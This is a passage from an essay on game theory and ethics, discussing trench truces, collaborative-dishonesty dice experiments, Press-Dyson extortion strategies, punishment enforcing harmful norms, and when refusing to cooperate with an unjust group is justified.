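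The soldiers backed these arrangements with threats. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show how well they could aim, and troops often answered one breach with two or three of their own. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* also stresses that the threat of damage held the truces together. But the soldiers seem to have developed some goodwill as well. Once, when men from both sides were standing in the open, a German salvo sent them diving for cover. A Saxon soldier then climbed back up, shouted that his unit was very sorry and hoped no one was hurt, and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod takes this as moral regret. An apology is also an easy way to avoid retaliation, though this man had to expose himself to enemy fire to make it.

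The soldiers had to deceive their own commanders to keep faith with the enemy. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. The generals saw the war as close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's losses are the other's gains. The Allies expected to benefit even from equal losses, because Germany would run out of men first. To a general, a soldier who deliberately missed was defecting. The British command eventually ended the truces, without really meaning to, by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid, because headquarters expected to see either prisoners or casualties.

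Axelrod treats the battalions facing each other as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He argues that shooting to kill was always better in the short run, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came. Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology*, replies that the soldiers generally weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, since holding fire reduced their own immediate risk. In an article for Good Authority, he notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in 1986. Northcott and Alexandrova examined the truces because they are the best-known case in which the dilemma has been applied in detail to a real event, and concluded that its success there is greatly overstated.

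The soldiers' threats don't settle this dispute. They fit Axelrod's account, but they also fit Gelman's, because holding fire is the safest immediate choice if the enemy will fire back within minutes. The moral question is the same either way. A commander could argue that a quiet sector let the Germans send men to a busier one, where other British soldiers would die. A soldier could answer that killing a few men across the wire would only lead to more deaths on his own side. To decide between them, we would have to know how the truces affected the rest of the war and whether it was worth fighting.

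### Lying together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, created a conflict between honesty and loyalty in the laboratory. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw this report, then did the same. If the two reports matched, each player earned that many euros, so two reported sixes brought them €6 each. Otherwise they got nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check their rolls.

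Honest pairs would have matched about 17 per cent of the time. The pairs reported matches 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who rolled both dice themselves. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the second player reported a match in every round. Five of the first players reported only sixes, and their partners matched them every time. In one pair, both players reported fours for five rounds. The first player then reported another four and the second reported a six, apparently to suggest that they switch to a number that paid more.

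Greed only partly explains this. When the second player got €1 whatever happened, pairs still reported matches about 42 per cent of the time, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. A repeat in Britain gave similar results. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that another team's replication found the same pattern but a smaller effect.

Lies in Weisel and Shalvi's game took money from a research budget, which may have made lying feel harmless. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined the results of experiments with 10,923 participants to see whether people lie less when their lies hurt someone else, such as another participant or a charity. On average they did, but this was clear only in tasks where partners reported at the same time. When partners reported in turn, as in that game, or made a joint decision,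 the harm to others made no reliable difference. Groups generally stopped well short of the largest possible lie, and people lied more when their partners did.

People who cheat together also risk being cheated by each other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) added this risk to the dice game. If the first player reported a six, the second could also report a six and both would earn 6, or report a five and take all 11. Players could also stay out and earn 2, which was more than an honest pair could expect. The 378 students in Rome played 30 rounds in groups of six, choosing partners from their group.

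| What players could see | Both reported six | Second player betrayed the first |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner's last report, without a name | 9% | 37% |
| Current partner's last report, with an identifying symbol | 12% | 39% |
| Everyone's last report, with identifying symbols | 39% | 31% |

Public records made the students better accomplices, much as they make sellers more honest. The students with public records were somewhat more dishonest when they rolled alone, but this probably didn't cause the difference, because people who lied more on their own were more likely to betray a partner. So those who stayed loyal to a fellow cheat were, on average, a little more honest in general, even though they were helping to defraud the experimenters.

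Leib suggests that organisations could forgive whistleblowers for their own part in a fraud. This is close to the prosecutor's offer to Tanya and Cinque. Competition authorities make a similar offer when they promise leniency to the first cartel member who confesses. The authorities are putting the conspirators in a prisoner's dilemma in the hope that one of them will defect.

### Extorting a partner

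Cooperation can also be unfair to one of the people cooperating. In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Demski describes a repeated game in which Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates only two-thirds of the time. Alice enforces these terms with the grim trigger, which means she defects forever if Bob breaks them. She averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓, which fits payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Bob does best to accept the terms, since mutual defection would bring him only 1.

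With these payoffs, two players can sustain full cooperation when δ is at least 1/2. If Alice repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once, Bob will accept this only when δ is at least about 0.83. Alice can therefore exploit Bob more when the relationship is more valuable. Demski calls the arrangement extortion, but Alice may not be acting in bad faith if Bob understood the terms and agreed to them.

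Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a subtler way to do what Alice's threat does. To use it in the book swap, Anna would need to remember only what happened last month and post her book with the following probabilities.

| Last month | Chance that Anna posts this month |
|---|---|
| Both posted | 11/13 |
| Anna posted and Ben kept his book | 1/2 |
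| Anna kept her book and Ben posted | 7/26 |
| Both kept their books | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved that over a long series of swaps these probabilities force the two players' average payoffs into a fixed relationship, whatever Ben does:

Anna's average − 1 = 3 × (Ben's average − 1)

Without trade, Anna and Ben would each get 1, and Anna gains three times as much above that as Ben does. Ben's best reply is to post every month. Anna then posts in 7 months out of 11, so she averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. This is almost the same as if she posted two months out of three, but she never has to announce a demand. If Ben keeps more of his books to try to do better, he lowers his own average and lowers hers by three times as much.

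Anna could replace the 3 with a larger number, but each increase would gain her less. Her average can't rise above 4⅓, and as it gets close to that, Ben's falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate. If she sets the number at 1, she can treat him fairly, and one version of the strategy is then tit for tat. Two extortioners do badly against each other because each would have to gain three times as much as the other. That is possible only if neither gains anything, so they end up keeping all their books.

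Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives Ben no advantage. His only way to resist is to refuse to cooperate and hope that Anna relents. They compare his position to that of the second player in an ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If Anna has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, his refusal is pointless.

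Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had people play against either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners earned more than every person they faced, but less than the generous players. People punished them by refusing to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's even more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs then earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This makes sense if people resist partly to change the other player's mind, since resisting a program that can't respond would be pointless.

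People also try extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. Extortion seems to work best on people who have nothing to gain by resisting, either because the extorter can't change course or because they have no better option.

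Suppose Ben works out what Anna is doing, tells her he will keep his books until she posts hers every month, and starts posting again when she does. During this protest he makes the move marked "defect" every month. If they had agreed on an honest monthly swap, he still does more to uphold that agreement than she did in the months when she posted.

### Punishment that supports bad rules

The book swap limits how much Anna and Ben can harm each other, because either can always get at least 1 by keeping their own book. Now suppose each can also spend 1 to make the other lose 3, perhaps by paying someone to spread a damaging rumour. The worst Ben can now do to Anna is keep his book and pay for the rumour, which leaves her with −2 even if she keeps hers.

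He can use this threat to make her post her book every month while he keeps his, which gives her 0 and him 5. Without the threat she would refuse, because she would then get 1. Suppose he answers each refusal with a month of rumours and then repeats his demand. By refusing once, she gains 1 now and loses 2 next month. With δ at 0.75, the expected loss is 1.5, so she gives in. If letting a refusal pass would make her stop obeying him for good, he has reason to carry out the threat, because he would give up 1 to protect 5 a month.

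In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, the blogger jessicata (2023) uses an imaginary dialogue to make the general point that adding costly punishment lowers the payoff people can guarantee themselves, so the folk theorem allows worse equilibria than before. One speaker concludes that such punishment is useless, because endlessly patient players could already sustain cooperation without it.

That goes too far for people with ordinary patience. With δ at 0.45, Anna and Ben can't sustain honest swaps just by threatening to stop trading. If each breach brought a month of rumours, Anna would gain 2 by cheating and lose 5 the next month, an expected loss of 2.25, so she would do better to stay honest. Someone who can spread rumours can use that threat to enforce either an honest swap or a monthly theft.

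Groups have the same problem. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise cooperation, or almost any other behaviour, in a large group if people also punish those who fail to punish. People are then punished for breaking a harmful rule and for not punishing others who break it. Demski mentions an extreme fictional example, a society in which everyone must kill anyone who doesn't enforce its terrible rules. Its members might all hate the rules and still obey them, because no one can safely disobey alone.

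People sometimes punish generosity as well as cheating. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported public goods experiments from cities around the world. In some places, people often paid to punish those who had contributed more than they themselves had. A generous person in such a group has a selfish reason to give less. A rule that people have long enforced strictly is stable, but it may not do anyone any good.

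### Whether it helps to count everyone as a player

A defender of the prisoner's dilemma could say that these examples misuse it. The heating-oil game has only two players because its table leaves out the customers. If we include everyone the firms' choices affect, collusion no longer looks like cooperation, and the model gives the right answer.

This reply is partly right. Game theory doesn't require us to count only the people making the deal, and the cartel's table was misleading mainly because it left out the customers. But adding them as a third player doesn't make the joint price rise a defection under Turner's definition, which requires one player to act for their own gain. Suppose both firms start by competing. If one raises its price alone, its earnings fall from 1 to 0, so neither firm can defect here. The harm comes when they raise their prices together. To call that a defection,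 we would have to treat the two firms as a single player that gains 4 while the customers lose 6.

Many of the people affected also can't respond. The town's customers can at least buy less oil, but a soldier in the next sector may never learn that there was a truce. If someone can't reward or punish the players, including that person's payoffs in the table changes the totals but gives the players no selfish reason to behave better.

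The dice experiment is the hardest case for the reply. The experimenters paid an average of €8.56 per round, compared with about €1.16 if everyone had been honest. The students gained exactly what the research budget lost, so the total didn't change if a euro counts equally wherever it goes. The students did wrong by lying about their dice, but comparing totals wouldn't show it. We could include the value of honesty in the payoffs, as Bicchieri does with norms, but we would first have to decide that the students owed the experimenters the truth.

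### Refusing to cooperate with an unjust group

If cooperation can be wrong, good faith may sometimes require refusing to cooperate. Christiano's rule, that people should choose as if everyone would know what kind of person they are, works poorly in such cases. Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, broadly agrees with the rule but asks what it implies for someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. Such a person might have Nazi neighbours who would be very disappointed to find out. Hoffman thinks their disappointment might be dangerous but should carry almost no moral weight.

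Christiano replied that hiding the family wouldn't have to mark someone as a dissident. It would show only that the person would act subversively if they had a dissident's views. Hoffman answered that revealing this was dangerous too, because the Nazis distrusted anyone who thought independently, even people who mostly agreed with them. A rule based on what others would think of you yields too easily when the others are a violent gang, and Hoffman argues that it needs a principle for deciding whose expectations to ignore.

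Hoffman contrasts this case with Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. Kant thought it would be wrong to lie even then. Hoffman finds Kant's view more defensible than most people do, because a habit of honesty is valuable in a mostly friendly society, and an honest person could still shut the door, yell at the murderer to go away or try to fight him off. When the murderer represents the government, the householder has much less reason to keep a general habit of openness with the authorities.

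Good faith also applies to particular arrangements with particular people. The householder has agreed to protect the family in the attic, and the family is relying on that. The officials at the door have only made a demand. The householder would deceive them by lying, but would break no understanding with them. Telling them the truth would mean cooperating with them and betraying the family.

The case is harder when a person has already joined the group. Suppose the manager of one of the oil firms decides that fixing prices is wrong. She could tell the other firm that she is ending the arrangement and then compete openly, or she could undercut it in secret while promising to keep her price high. Both count as defecting, and either would help the customers. But she would deceive nobody by ending the arrangement openly, whereas if she undercut her rival in secret, she would just be seeking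 a bigger profit. It would have been simplest to turn down the deal before anyone relied on her.

Someone who refuses an unjust demand still has some other obligations to the people who make it. Hoffman points out that even enemies can cooperate to limit a conflict, for example by keeping lines of communication open for surrender. A soldier who accepts a truce so that both sides can collect their wounded ought to keep it, however bad the other side's cause.

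The danger is that anyone who wants to break a promise can decide that the other side is unjust. Hoffman thinks people are bad at working out in the moment when to treat others as enemies, and would rather they relied on settled principles. It also helps to ask whether someone would still refuse to cooperate if they had nothing to gain. The householder risks their life by refusing, whereas Tanya goes free by confessing. The householder's risk makes self-interest an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that refusing is right, because fanatics make sacrifices too.
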